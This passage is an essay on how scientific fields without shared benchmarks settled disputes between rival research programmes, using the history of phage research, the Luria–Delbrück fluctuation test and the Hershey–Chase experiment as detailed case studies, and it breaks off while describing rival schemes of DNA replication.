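# How research fields without shared benchmarks resolved disputes between rival agendas

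## What it means to compete without a shared test

A research agenda, or programme, is a line of work with its own questions, methods and standard of success. Most sciences contain several at any time. In some sciences, the competing groups share a benchmark, which is a public task with fixed data and a scoring rule that they all accept as a measure of progress. In image recognition, the usual example, each group runs its software on the same photographs, and the group with the fewest errors is ahead.

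Other fields have gone for decades with several agendas and no such test. Their researchers still compete for students, grants and journal space, but they cannot show who is winning by a standard their rivals would accept. AI alignment, the research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, is largely in this position. In older fields that faced the same problem, some disputes ended, some shrank, and one has continued for about a century. Their history gives some idea of what might help.

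### Four fields with rival programmes

In the 1940s and 1950s, biologists, chemists and physicists were trying to find out what genes are made of and how cells copy them. Many expected the answer to the first question to be protein. After researchers accepted that it was DNA, they proposed rival schemes for how the molecule duplicates. Some of the field's founders had agreed early on to study the same few phages (viruses that infect bacteria) so that laboratories could compare their results.

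Statisticians have disagreed since at least the 1920s about what a probability is. Frequentists define it as how often something happens in the long run, while Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, which a person should revise by a fixed rule as data come in. The two camps can draw different conclusions from the same dataset without either making an arithmetic error.

A cognitive architecture is a computer model of the mind's fixed mechanisms, such as memory and attention, on which researchers build models of many tasks. Soar and ACT-R are the best known, and for a long time each research group mostly showed its architecture working on tasks it chose itself. A project called AMBR later gave several architectures the same task.

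Research centres in several countries have built their own climate models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. The models share most of their physics but treat clouds and other small-scale processes differently, so they give different amounts of warming for the same rise in carbon dioxide. Since the 1990s the centres have run them under common conditions in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP).

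| Field | Rivals | Period | Question in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early molecular biology | Protein against DNA; rival schemes of DNA copying | 1940s and 1950s | What carries heredity, and how do cells copy it? |
| Foundations of statistics | Frequentists and Bayesians | 1920s to the present | What is a probability, and how should one reason from data? |
| Cognitive architectures | Soar, ACT-R and others | 1980s to the present | Which fixed mechanisms produce human thought? |
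| Climate modelling | Models from different research centres | 1960s to the present | How much will the climate warm, and where? |

These four cases are hand-picked. Each is well documented, and in each somebody tried a recognisable device for dealing with the dispute. Fields whose rival schools faded away and left little trace are missing, so we can't infer from these cases how often any device works. At most, they show that a device worked somewhere and what had to be in place for it to work.

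### The common task framework

These fields lacked what the linguist Mark Liberman named the common task framework. *50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017) argued that this way of organising competition was the crucial and under-appreciated cause of machine learning's success. The framework has three parts: a public set of training data, in which each item comes with some measurements and the correct label; enrolled competitors, who try to find a rule for predicting the label; and a referee, who runs each rule on a second set of data that the competitors have never seen and reports the score automatically. Without the hidden data, a competitor could do well by memorising the answers.

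Donoho's history of the common task framework, which follows Liberman's, begins in the 1960s, when John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, evaluated American research on machine translation. Pierce concluded that the researchers had fallen for the glamour of linguistic theories and had little translation to show for it. His verdict nearly ended the American effort for decades. Work resumed when a team at IBM began training programs on Canadian government documents that existed in both English and French. By the late 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA had adopted the framework for translation, which gave sceptics like Pierce a score to judge the work by. DARPA hired the standards institute NIST to keep the hidden data and act as referee.

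Liberman reports that error rates since then have fallen by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. If the fall were 10% a year, for instance, an error rate of 40% would fall to about 14% after ten years. Most of the decline comes from many small improvements.

Donoho went further and said that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially the ones that applied the framework systematically. This is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way, because people set up common tasks where success is easy to score. It is harder to dispute that when two groups report results on different data, a reader cannot tell a better algorithm from an easier dataset, as *ML scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) explains. Scientific machine learning is an example. According to *Common Task Framework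 For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), its literature has no common standard and suffers from weak baselines, biased reporting and inconsistent evaluation.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Persuading rivals to care about the score is harder than publishing a dataset and a metric, which anyone can do.

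Each of the four fields lacked a different part of a shared test. Early phage workers lacked common data, since a result on one laboratory's virus might not hold for another's. The builders of cognitive architectures lacked a common task. Climate modellers have a great deal of common data but no proper hidden test set, because they already know the past record when they build their models, and the decades that would settle the matter have not happened yet. Statisticians have had plenty of shared data but lack an agreed score.

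### What a benchmark can and cannot settle

It helps here to separate disagreements about a fact, about which method is more useful, and about what counts as success.

Two friends who disagree about whether the last train leaves at 11:40 or 12:10 disagree about a fact, and they can settle it by waiting on the platform. Two commuters who both want to get to work sooner may disagree about method, with one preferring to cycle and the other to take the bus. They can settle it by timing both for a fortnight, at least for that route and season. Two parents who judge a school differently, one by its exam results and the other by whether the children come home happy, disagree about what success is. A league table of exam results will settle the question for the first parent but not for the second.

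Benchmarks work best when everyone already shares a goal and they only have to compare ways of reaching it. They can also help with questions of fact, as long as someone has the answer. In CASP, a contest held roughly every two years since 1994, entrants receive the chemical sequence of a protein and predict its three-dimensional shape. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, describes a contest in which the organisers created the answer themselves. Stephen Ruberg and co-authors wanted better methods for finding subgroups of patients in drug trials, so they generated artificial data containing known subgroups and asked more than 100 competitors to find them.

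A competition is hard to judge when nobody can observe the right answer, as with questions about causes. No one can watch the same patient both take a drug and not take it, so the drug's true effect on that patient never appears in any dataset. *Statistical modeling* (2020) therefore holds that a common task about causes needs additional assumptions before the competition can work, and people who reject those assumptions have no reason to accept the score.

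A shared benchmark cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as success, because its scoring rule already assumes an answer. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman complained that nearly all academic statisticians (98%, by his estimate) built models of how their data had arisen, and urged them to care more about predicting accurately. David Cox, another statistician, replied that predictive success was not the primary basis for choosing a model. A prediction contest between the two camps would have been easy to run but would not have settled the dispute, because Cox objected to using prediction as the main test of a model.

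A benchmark may end a dispute about what counts as success without resolving it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends common tasks but notes that some communities that adopted them came to optimise one accuracy measure and neglect other properties that scientists want from a model. If careers depend on the score, people who care about something else may leave. Benchmarks are also temporary. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was once a standard test of image classification. Even fairly simple programs now beat people at it, and the field has moved on to harder sets.

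Scientific disputes usually mix disagreements about facts, methods and what counts as success. Two climate groups may disagree about how clouds respond to warming, whether a finer grid is worth the computing time, and whether a model should above all match past temperatures or get the rainfall right. A test that everyone accepts for one of these questions can leave the others unresolved.

### When a prediction fails

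The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a failed prediction doesn't settle a dispute, even when the rivals agree on what to measure, because no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. To predict an instrument reading from the hypothesis that light is a stream of particles, a physicist must also make assumptions about how particles behave in water and how the instrument works. If the reading differs from the prediction, either the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

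Duhem's own example was Léon Foucault's test of the speed of light in water. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, the particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light travels faster in air. Duhem held that this refuted the particular system that Newton, Laplace and Biot had built, and that physicists could have constructed another particle theory to fit the result if they had wanted to.

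When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, this time close to the sun, and called it Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, later explained Mercury's orbit. Until astronomers had searched for the planets with telescopes, the two proposals looked much alike as ways to save Newton's theory.

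In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher Larry Laudan objects to the stronger conclusion some people draw, that evidence can never really decide between theories. He argues that it confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable. One can always rescue a hypothesis by changing some other assumption, but some rescues are silly. Laudan seems right, and his point explains how a discriminating experiment, one for which the rivals predict different results, can sometimes end an argument. Such an experiment works best when both sides already accept the background assumptions, because the loser then has few other things to blame.

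### When rivals judge by different standards

Duhem's problem arises even among people who agree on what makes a theory good, but the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn claimed that rivals often don't agree on that. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that the procedures scientists ordinarily use to evaluate work within a tradition cannot settle a choice between traditions. Each school judges new work by its likeness to the achievements it already admires, and the schools may not agree on which problems a theory ought to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives the example of gravity. Many people in the seventeenth century thought Newton's account was poor because it had bodies pulling on each other across empty space without any mechanism. Once Newton's theory had become the model of good physics, the lack of a mechanism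 was no objection to Coulomb's similar law of electrical attraction.

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing science to mob psychology. Kuhn (1972) replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that scientists do share standards. They want theories to be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful of new findings. But these standards are vague and conflict with one another. In the eighteenth-century dispute over burning, the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction. The older phlogiston theory, on which burning things give off a substance, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Each theory was more accurate in some respect, so chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more. Kuhn thought they could disagree about that without being unscientific.

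On this view, rival schools have much in common but no common measure. A benchmark can then be seen as an agreement about weights made before the results come in. Without such an agreement, each school applies its own weights afterwards and tends to conclude that it is ahead.

### How disputes end

Yet many scientific disputes do end. The standard collection on the subject is Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), *Scientific Controversies*, which includes a chapter by philosopher Ernan McMullin on how controversies terminate. In another chapter, Beauchamp (1987), *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, points out that "closure" blurs an important difference, since a controversy can stop with a final resolution or well short of one. It helps to use "closure" for the end of active dispute, whatever the reason, and "resolution" for cases where evidence or argument convinced the parties.

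Researchers can resolve a dispute even when they weigh the evidence differently. Pirozelli (2021), in *The structure of scientific controversies*, reconstructs Kuhn's account of how this happens. A dispute is easy to settle when one theory beats its rivals by every standard in use, but Pirozelli doubts that this happens often. More commonly, a few researchers take up a new approach early and produce results with it. Some colleagues find those results convincing and produce more, and the approach gradually spreads through the field. A few people may never come round, as with Joseph Priestley, one of the discoverers of oxygen, who never accepted the oxygen theory. Because unanimity is so rare, a dispute has to count as resolved once nearly everyone is convinced.

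Closure can also come by procedure or negotiation. Engelhardt and Caplan's collection includes the controversy over whether homosexuality is a disease. The American Psychiatric Association removed it from its list of disorders in 1973, and its members upheld the decision in a ballot the next year. The ballot settled the official question without anyone having to persuade the psychiatrists who lost. Competing research agendas seldom face a deadline that forces a vote, though a funding committee with one grant to award is in a similar position.

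Some disputes are abandoned because people lose interest or the money runs out. The American machine translation effort of the 1960s ended roughly this way. Pierce's verdict stopped most of the work without establishing whether the linguistic theories behind it were true. Someone who looked only at the number of active researchers could easily have concluded that the theories had been refuted.

Finally, the dispute may not end, and the rival programmes may coexist for a long time, perhaps borrowing each other's tools. Philosophers who call themselves pluralists think this is healthy and that science does better with many approaches. Ross (2025) disagrees in a doctoral thesis on how biologists combined genetics with evolutionary theory between about 1920 and 1950. Ross argues that different approaches to a problem should count as conflicting until someone shows otherwise, and that science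 succeeds because of the friction between them, together with a striving for truth. This argument draws on one historical episode and may not carry over to every field. But it puts the burden on people who say that two programmes are merely doing different things to show that the programmes make no incompatible claims about the same subject.

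## Agreeing on common material: the phage workers of the 1940s

A bacteriophage, or phage, typically attaches to a bacterium and multiplies inside it. About half an hour later the cell bursts, a process called lysis, and releases some 200 new virus particles. Phages appealed to anyone who wanted to know how genes copy themselves, because a phage is very small and multiplies this quickly in a glass dish.

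Biologists had known about phages since the 1910s, but by the late 1930s they still agreed on little about them. The electron microscopist Thomas Anderson later remembered the literature as a "mud-flat of conflicting reports, groundless speculations, and heated but pointless polemics". The remark appears in *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of the physicist Max Delbrück.

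Part of the trouble was that the laboratories were studying different things. Until 1944 most workers used phages and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, according to another chapter of the memoir, the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993). Subedi and Barr (2021), in *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, grew the same kind of phage in two closely related strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and got 190 new particles per infected cell in one strain and 109 in the other. Two careful laboratories using different phages or bacteria could have published those numbers in 1940 and argued about them for years without either being wrong.

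### What the phage workers agreed to

Delbrück was a German theoretical physicist who came to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 to study heredity. He tried fruit flies first, but the papers had become too specialised for him to follow. A colleague, Emory Ellis, showed him how to count viruses by eye. As Delbrück recalled in *How It Was*, an interview about his career, a researcher spreads phages over a dish covered with bacteria, and by the next morning each particle has made a hole about a millimetre wide. Counting the holes, which phage workers call plaques, gives the number of particles.

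Delbrück and Ellis turned this into the one-step growth experiment. The experimenter leaves phages and bacteria together for a few minutes, dilutes the mixture so heavily that new particles rarely reach another cell, and then counts plaques from samples taken at intervals. The count stays flat for a while, jumps as the infected cells burst, and levels off. Dividing the increase by the number of infected cells gives the yield per cell.

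At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working on phage in New York, and in 1943 the two contacted Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. These three were the core of what became known as the phage group. Delbrück and Luria already shared some material. Luria's *Mutations of Bacterial Viruses* (1945) describes experiments on a single bacterial strain, *E. coli* B, with two viruses still known by Greek letters.

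In 1944 Delbrück negotiated a wider agreement, which the group called the "phage treaty". Members would concentrate on seven phages, numbered T1 to T7, and grow them all in *E. coli* B. The seven had little in common except that they could all destroy that strain. They were convenient, but nobody had shown that they were typical of phages in general.

The third part was technique. Bertani (2004), in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century*, remembers Delbrück as outspoken about the need for precisely standardised methods as well as common phages. Delbrück had some reason to care. Around the time he met Luria, he wanted to work on a phage that attacks staphylococcus. Krueger, the researcher who had described it, had told him that counting plaques did not work for this phage and that it needed a much more complicated procedure. But Luria had got the same phage from Krueger and was counting its plaques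 all the time, so Delbrück went to New York to see for himself. Luria later thought that the complicated procedure was part of the reason Krueger's results had been so odd.

### Keeping people to it

Delbrück had no power to enforce any of this. He was a junior physics instructor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary. Researchers probably kept to the common material mainly because they could compare a result on T2 in *E. coli* B with everybody else's, whereas they would have had nothing to compare with a result on a phage from the local sewer.

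Newcomers learned the group's way of working at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory on Long Island. Delbrück gave the first course in 1945 and was the main instructor for the first three. Applicants had to pass an arithmetic test because, Delbrück (1978) explained, he had once tried to teach the subject to Vanderbilt undergraduates, who could not divide 5 × 10⁷ by 3 × 10⁴. Phage workers dilute their samples many thousandfold before counting, so they need this kind of arithmetic to work out how many phages were in the original sample.

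Delbrück remembered the course as more Luria's idea than his own. Luria thought that phage would never become an important line of research unless more people came into it. The course ran for 26 years and taught well over 400 students. Of the about 130 who took it in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, though some would surely have done so anyway. Delbrück also valued the other students because they could now understand the phage literature, which gave the group an audience able to check its claims.

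Former students sent others to the course. The physicist Leo Szilard took it in 1947, and the geneticist Karl Gordon Lark (2015) recalled that Szilard and his laboratory colleagues later decided Lark should take it too. Lark wrote to Milislav Demerec, the director at Cold Spring Harbor, asking for a job that would cover the tuition. Demerec had no jobs but passed the letter to Mark Adams, who by then ran the course and soon accepted him.

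The phage workers also held meetings, the first of which drew eight people to Nashville in 1947. From 1950 they met every year at Cold Spring Harbor, eventually with hundreds attending. Molecular biologists went a long time without a professional society of their own, and the annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969) gives some of the reasons people offered, such as being too interested in research to set up committees. In many years the laboratory's annual symposium served the purpose of a society, and people who missed it could come to the phage meeting or lecture to the students on the course.

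Delbrück's personality also did much to bring the group into agreement. The National Academy of Sciences' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* describes his laboratory, after he moved back to Caltech in 1947, as the group's "Vatican", where most of the disciples took their orders. The description is a joke, but it suggests that his colleagues found his opinion hard to ignore.

### What the common phages could settle

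The agreement's main benefit was that one laboratory's measurement could now contradict another's. If the laboratories in St. Louis and Nashville measured the yield of T2 in *E. coli* B by the same method and got very different answers, at least one of them had made a mistake.

Working on the same phages also let researchers compare different kinds of evidence about them. Delbrück's review *Bacterial viruses or bacteriophages* (1946) reports that sorting the seven phages by their reactions with antibodies gave exactly the same groups as sorting them by their shape under the electron microscope. This comparison would have been impossible if one laboratory had done the antibody work and another had photographed different phages. The review gives four main reasons for the field's recent progress: the concentration on a few viruses, the one-step growth experiment, the electron microscope and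 the proof that bacteria can become resistant to a virus without being exposed to it. Delbrück was not a neutral judge of his own treaty, but the antibody result supports his view that concentrating on a few viruses helped.

The choice was partly lucky, because T2, T4 and T6 turned out to be close relatives, so workers could often treat findings about one as findings about all three. In the 1950s workers shifted their attention from T2 to T4. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* attributes this shift mainly to two projects that happened to use T4: Seymour Benzer's detailed mapping of two of its genes, and a large collection of mutants that Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar made and shared freely. Nobody needed a new treaty for this change, because the best tools were now available for T4.

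The phages have also stayed fairly constant. Subedi and Barr compared a stock of T4 from 1972 with stocks from two present-day laboratories and found 8 and 13 genetic differences, in a genome of about 169,000 letters. They found no difference in how the three stocks grew.

But the agreement provided no way to score results or choose between theories. In the terms of the common task framework, the phage workers had the public data but no referee, and no label that competitors had to predict. Two people could both work on T2, get identical yields and still disagree about what genes are made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group in New York reported that purified DNA could change the heredity of pneumonia bacteria. As Delbrück remembered it, scientists split at once between those who accepted this and those who suspected that a little protein in the samples was causing the change. Sharing seven phages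 did not show which side was right. The fluctuation test and the Hershey–Chase experiment did help to decide between theories. Both used phages from the standard set, but researchers still had to devise the experiments.

### The cost: lysogeny

Phage workers had chosen the T phages because these kill their host, but some phages don't, or at least not right away. They become part of the bacterium's hereditary material and lie dormant, a condition called lysogeny. The bacterium survives, divides and passes on the ability to produce phages, and occasionally one of its descendants bursts and releases some. A laboratory could study the T phages for years without seeing lysogeny.

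Lysogeny was already an old controversy. *The Contributions – and Collapse – of Lamarckian Heredity in Pasteurian Molecular Biology* (Loison, Gayon and Burian, 2017) traces it to the 1920s, when the microbiologist Jules Bordet described bacteria that could, generation after generation, make other bacteria burst, although they seemed to contain no active phage. Bordet attributed this to an inherited disturbance of the whole cell's nutrition. Eugène Wollman, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, thought the bacteria were passing on some kind of particle.

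By the 1940s most microbiologists doubted that lysogeny was real. A culture that seemed lysogenic might simply contain a few ordinary phages, and this was very hard to rule out. Delbrück was one of the doubters, and the 1946 review criticized ambiguities in how people defined lysogeny. Eugène Wollman was no longer there to respond. His colleague André Lwoff (1987) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the Germans arrested Wollman and his wife and collaborator, Elisabeth, at the Pasteur Institute during the war and deported them, and that the couple disappeared in an extermination camp.

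Lwoff took up Wollman's problem in 1949. He had met the phage group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and liked the atmosphere, but he never took the course. He had trained on single-celled animals, was uncomfortable with statistics, and preferred watching individual cells to measuring populations. He chose a lysogenic strain of *Bacillus megaterium*, whose cells are unusually large, and bought equipment for moving single bacteria under a microscope.

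With his assistant Antoinette Gutmann, Lwoff put one bacterium in a tiny drop of liquid. When it divided, they moved one of the daughters to a new drop, and they repeated this for 19 generations, checking along the way that the liquid contained no free phages. The bacteria were still lysogenic at the end, so the ability to make phages had to be part of what they inherited. The first bacterium could not simply have passed down ordinary phages stuck to its surface, because every descendant would have needed at least one. Nineteen doublings produce 2¹⁹, or 524,288, descendants, and no bacterium could carry that many phages.

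Watching single cells also showed how the phages got out. Now and then a bacterium vanished in less than a second, and dozens of phages appeared in the drop. Neighbouring cells often burst together, which suggested that something in their surroundings was triggering it. Lwoff and two new collaborators spent a month trying chemicals, none of which worked. Then Lwoff, partly out of frustration, put the bacteria under an ultraviolet lamp, and the cells burst en masse. Bacteria without the dormant phage did not burst under the lamp, so the radiation alone was not destroying the cells. Lwoff named the dormant form the prophage.

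Lwoff denied that Delbrück's disbelief was a key reason for his own work on the subject, and Delbrück seems to have changed his mind fairly quickly. A widely used laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, turned out to carry a prophage called lambda, which ultraviolet light also activates. The review *Lysogenic Induction* cites work on lambda by Jean Weigle and Delbrück. The Wollmans' son Élie, who worked in Lwoff's department, spent time in Delbrück's laboratory, and many of the American phage workers later spent time in Paris.

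Researchers then settled on new common material, phage lambda and *E. coli* K-12. François Jacob, another member of Lwoff's department, said in an interview with Web of Stories that the Paris group chose them because the tools for studying their genetics already existed. Those tools came partly from Esther and Joshua Lederberg in Wisconsin. In *Genetic Studies of Lysogenicity in Escherichia coli*, Lederberg and Lederberg (1953) noted that recent work on *E. coli* phages had covered the ones that promptly burst their hosts, and set out to study the more lasting relationship between phage and host. The phage group had been unable to see this relationship in its standard host, strain B, but it was present in K-12, a close relative.

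Bertani, who himself studied phages that can lie dormant, thinks that restricting material helps laboratories build on one another's work, but that too much restriction stifles new areas and postpones discoveries. That seems fair, but the treaty wasn't the only cause of the delay, since most microbiologists outside the group also doubted lysogeny. The treaty did ensure that the people best equipped to count phages spent their time on seven that gave them no reason to change their minds. Lwoff's first experiments came only five years after the treaty. The delay might well have been longer if Delbrück had been able to bind every laboratory, including Lwoff's in Paris.

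### Why they could agree at all

The group was tiny. Luria later said that in 1940 he and Delbrück were probably the only two people interested in phage from the standpoint of molecular biology. Because the phage workers spent their summers at the same laboratory, they could agree on seven viruses by talking to each other.

The material was also cheap. Ellis had started with an autoclave, an oven, a few dozen pipettes and dishes, and a litre of Los Angeles sewage, from which he isolated his first phage. Researchers did not have to abandon an expensive instrument to join, and Delbrück, who was asking them to, had already earned some trust. Anderson said that Delbrück's early papers stood out as a little green island of logic in the mud-flat.

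Most members had little to lose by switching. Delbrück came from physics and Gus Doermann, an early recruit, from bread mould genetics, so neither had years of results on some other phage to protect. Those who did have such results could not compare them with anyone else's. Demerec gave up more, dropping fruit flies for bacteria and phages after a career in classical genetics, but the treaty did not depend on many people making such a sacrifice.

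Researchers could also join without conceding a theory. Someone who thought genes were protein could adopt T2 as comfortably as someone who favoured DNA, since nobody knew in advance which view the results would support. Lysogeny was the exception, because researchers who studied dormant phages would have had to give up their subject to work only on T1 to T7.

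## Experiments that split rival hypotheses in early molecular biology

If a researcher adds phage to a cloudy tube of bacteria, the liquid clears within a few hours as the cells burst. It often turns cloudy again hours or days later because a few bacteria have survived, and their descendants can resist that phage for many generations. Biologists had been arguing about these survivors since the 1920s. Luria and Delbrück's *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943) describes two camps. Félix d'Herelle, a co-discoverer of phages, and many others believed that contact with the virus made some bacteria resistant. Others, including the virologist Macfarlane Burnet, believed that a few bacteria had already mutated by chance and that the virus only killed the rest.

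Sharing phages and host strains could not settle this dispute. Researchers could identify resistant bacteria only by adding phage, and both camps expected the survivors and their offspring to be resistant.

### The fluctuation test

Luria thought of an indirect test at a faculty dance in February 1943. Robert Robbins quotes Luria's account of it in an introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper. Luria was teasing a colleague about losing dimes in a slot machine when the colleague hit the jackpot. A slot machine usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a lot, and Luria realised that resistant bacteria should turn up in the same pattern if they came from mutations.

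The experiment needed separate cultures, each started from at most a few hundred bacteria. Luria let them grow, spread bacteria from each on a plate covered with phage, and counted the resistant colonies. If contact with phage causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, whichever culture it comes from. The counts should then follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare independent events produce. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals its mean.

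If mutations cause resistance, the number of resistant bacteria in a culture depends on when the mutations happened. A mutation *g* generations before the test leaves 2^*g* resistant descendants, but it is also 2^*g* times rarer than a mutation in the last generation, because the culture had 2^*g* times fewer bacteria. These two effects cancel out in the mean, so each generation contributes equally to it. But the variance depends on the square of the family size, so mutations ten generations back add about a thousand times as much to it as mutations in the last generation.

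In experiment 16, the counts from 20 cultures were 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0 and 35. The mean is 11.35 and the variance is about 715. (Luria and Delbrück printed 694, after subtracting an allowance for sampling error.) Either variance is more than 60 times the mean. A Poisson distribution with that mean would produce a count of zero about once in 85,000 cultures, but Luria got 11 zeros in 20.

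Careless plating could also have made the counts vary. To check, Luria took ten samples from each of three cultures. The means were 16.7, 51.4 and 3.3, and the variances were 15, 27 and 3.8, roughly what chance would produce. The large variation appeared only between cultures that had grown separately.

The share of cultures without resistant bacteria can also be used to estimate the mutation rate. The number of mutations per culture, unlike the number of mutants, should follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of cultures with no mutation is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of mutations per culture. For experiment 16, this gives *m* = −ln(11/20), or about 0.60. That is too low, because Luria plated only two-fifths of each culture, and some cultures that appeared to have no mutants probably had them in the unplated portion. Luria and Delbrück therefore used experiment 23, in which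 Luria had plated whole cultures. In that experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, so *m* = −ln(29/87), or about 1.10. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, and the estimated rate is about three mutations per billion bacteria per division cycle.

*Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed Luria and Delbrück's two largest experiments with modern statistics and confirmed that contact with the virus alone could not explain the results. But in one experiment, the odds favoured mutation alone by only two or three to one over a mixture of earlier mutations and resistance caused by contact. In the other, experiment 23, a few cultures had so many resistant bacteria that no model fitted, and Holmes and colleagues suspect contamination or some unknown process. Luria and Delbrück had also noticed the excess, and suggested that bacteria might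 mutate more often while growing fast.

So the experiment ruled out the pure contact hypothesis, but not every contribution from contact. That distinction matters more now than it did in 1943, because we now know that some bacteria can store pieces of a phage's DNA and pass the resulting immunity to their offspring, using a system called CRISPR. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that a different strain of *E. coli* might have made the results harder to interpret. Luria and Delbrück seem to have been lucky in using strain B, which soon became the phage group's standard host.

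### Why Avery's experiment left room for protein

Bacteria that mutate presumably have genes, but counting colonies could not show what the genes were made of. Avery's group studied that question in pneumococci, which cause a common form of pneumonia. In 1928 the British medical researcher Fred Griffith had injected mice with both live pneumococci of a harmless type and dead ones of a dangerous type. Many of the mice died, and their blood contained live bacteria of the dangerous type. Something in the dead bacteria had changed the living ones, and their descendants inherited the change.

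In *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation*, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty (1944) purified the substance that transforms bacteria and found that it behaved like DNA. Enzymes that digest protein or RNA had no effect on it, while preparations that break down DNA destroyed its activity. As little as 0.003 micrograms was enough to cause transformation. Still, Avery and colleagues allowed that the activity might come from minute amounts of something else attached to the DNA.

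Alfred Mirsky, a colleague at the Rockefeller Institute, pressed this objection for years. According to Harvard University's *Nobel Avery Snub*, Mirsky argued that supposedly pure DNA could contain 1 or 2% protein. Rollin Hotchkiss, in Avery's laboratory, then showed that the transforming substance contained no more than 0.02%. But even at that purity, 0.003 micrograms of the substance could still contain about seven million protein molecules of ordinary size. Stegenga's *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* (2011) explains that the enzyme tests were also inconclusive, because DNA might have shielded a little protein from digestion. Duhem's problem arose again, since someone who believed in protein genes could accept every measurement and still blame a contaminant.

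Biologists also had good reasons to prefer protein. Most chemists thought DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, which would have made it unable to carry different messages, whereas proteins were obviously varied. Biologists were not even certain that pneumococci had genes. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky thought the transforming substance might cause a specific mutation without itself being hereditary material.

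### Hershey and Chase's blender

Hershey and Chase studied the question with T2, one of the standard phages, in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage* (1952). T2's protein contains sulphur and its DNA contains phosphorus, so they could track each separately with radioactive sulphur and phosphorus. They let labelled phages infect bacteria, then used a Waring blender to tear off whatever was still stuck to the outside of the cells. The blender removed 75% of the sulphur but only 15% of the phosphorus, and the bacteria could still produce new phages. The new phages contained less than 1% of their parents' sulphur and at least 30% of their parents' phosphorus.

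In Hershey and Chase's experiment, most of the protein apparently stayed outside the bacteria while most of the DNA went in. But a quarter of the sulphur remained with the bacteria, far more than the 1 or 2% residue that bothered Mirsky. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, argues that the experiment had too much contamination to show that the phage's genes were DNA. Hershey and Chase themselves wrote only that the DNA had "some function" and warned against drawing further chemical conclusions. A year later, Hershey argued that DNA was probably not the only thing that determined heredity. Some protein does enter the cell with the DNA. According to *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith I*, Hershey knew that the phage had proteins packed inside it, and later work found that most if not all phages inject some.

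Yet many people who had doubted Avery accepted this result. Stegenga argues convincingly that other evidence had changed the picture by then. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum showed that bacteria exchange genes. By 1951 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species, so DNA could not be the same repeated pattern in all of them. Hotchkiss had also used DNA to transfer drug resistance, which made transformation look less like a peculiarity of pneumococcal coats. Together these results removed most of the independent reasons for doubting Avery.

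Hershey and Chase also used a completely different method from Avery's. Contamination would have had to distort the results in both pneumococci and phages, which was harder to believe than a single mistake. It probably helped that they presented the result to phage workers who had handled T2 themselves. Even so, Cobb finds no single moment when biologists agreed that genes were DNA. Avery convinced some, Hershey and Chase convinced others, and the double helix convinced others in 1953. As late as 1961, an article in *Nature* still allowed that genes might be protein.

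### Three ways to copy a double helix

In James Watson and Francis Crick's model, DNA has two strands wound around each other. Each strand is a chain of four kinds of units, called bases, and each base pairs with only one kind on the other strand, so the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. Watson and Crick suggested that the strands separate and that the cell builds a new partner for each, a scheme now called semiconservative replication. Macmillan's *The Meselson-Stahl Experiment* notes that they had no evidence for this when they proposed it.

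The two main alternatives were conservative and dispersive replication. In conservative replication, the original helix stays intact and the cell makes an entirely new one. In dispersive replication, every strand becomes a mix of old and new pieces. Delbrück proposed a dispersive scheme in 1954 because unwinding such a long helix seemed to pose a serious mechanical problem.

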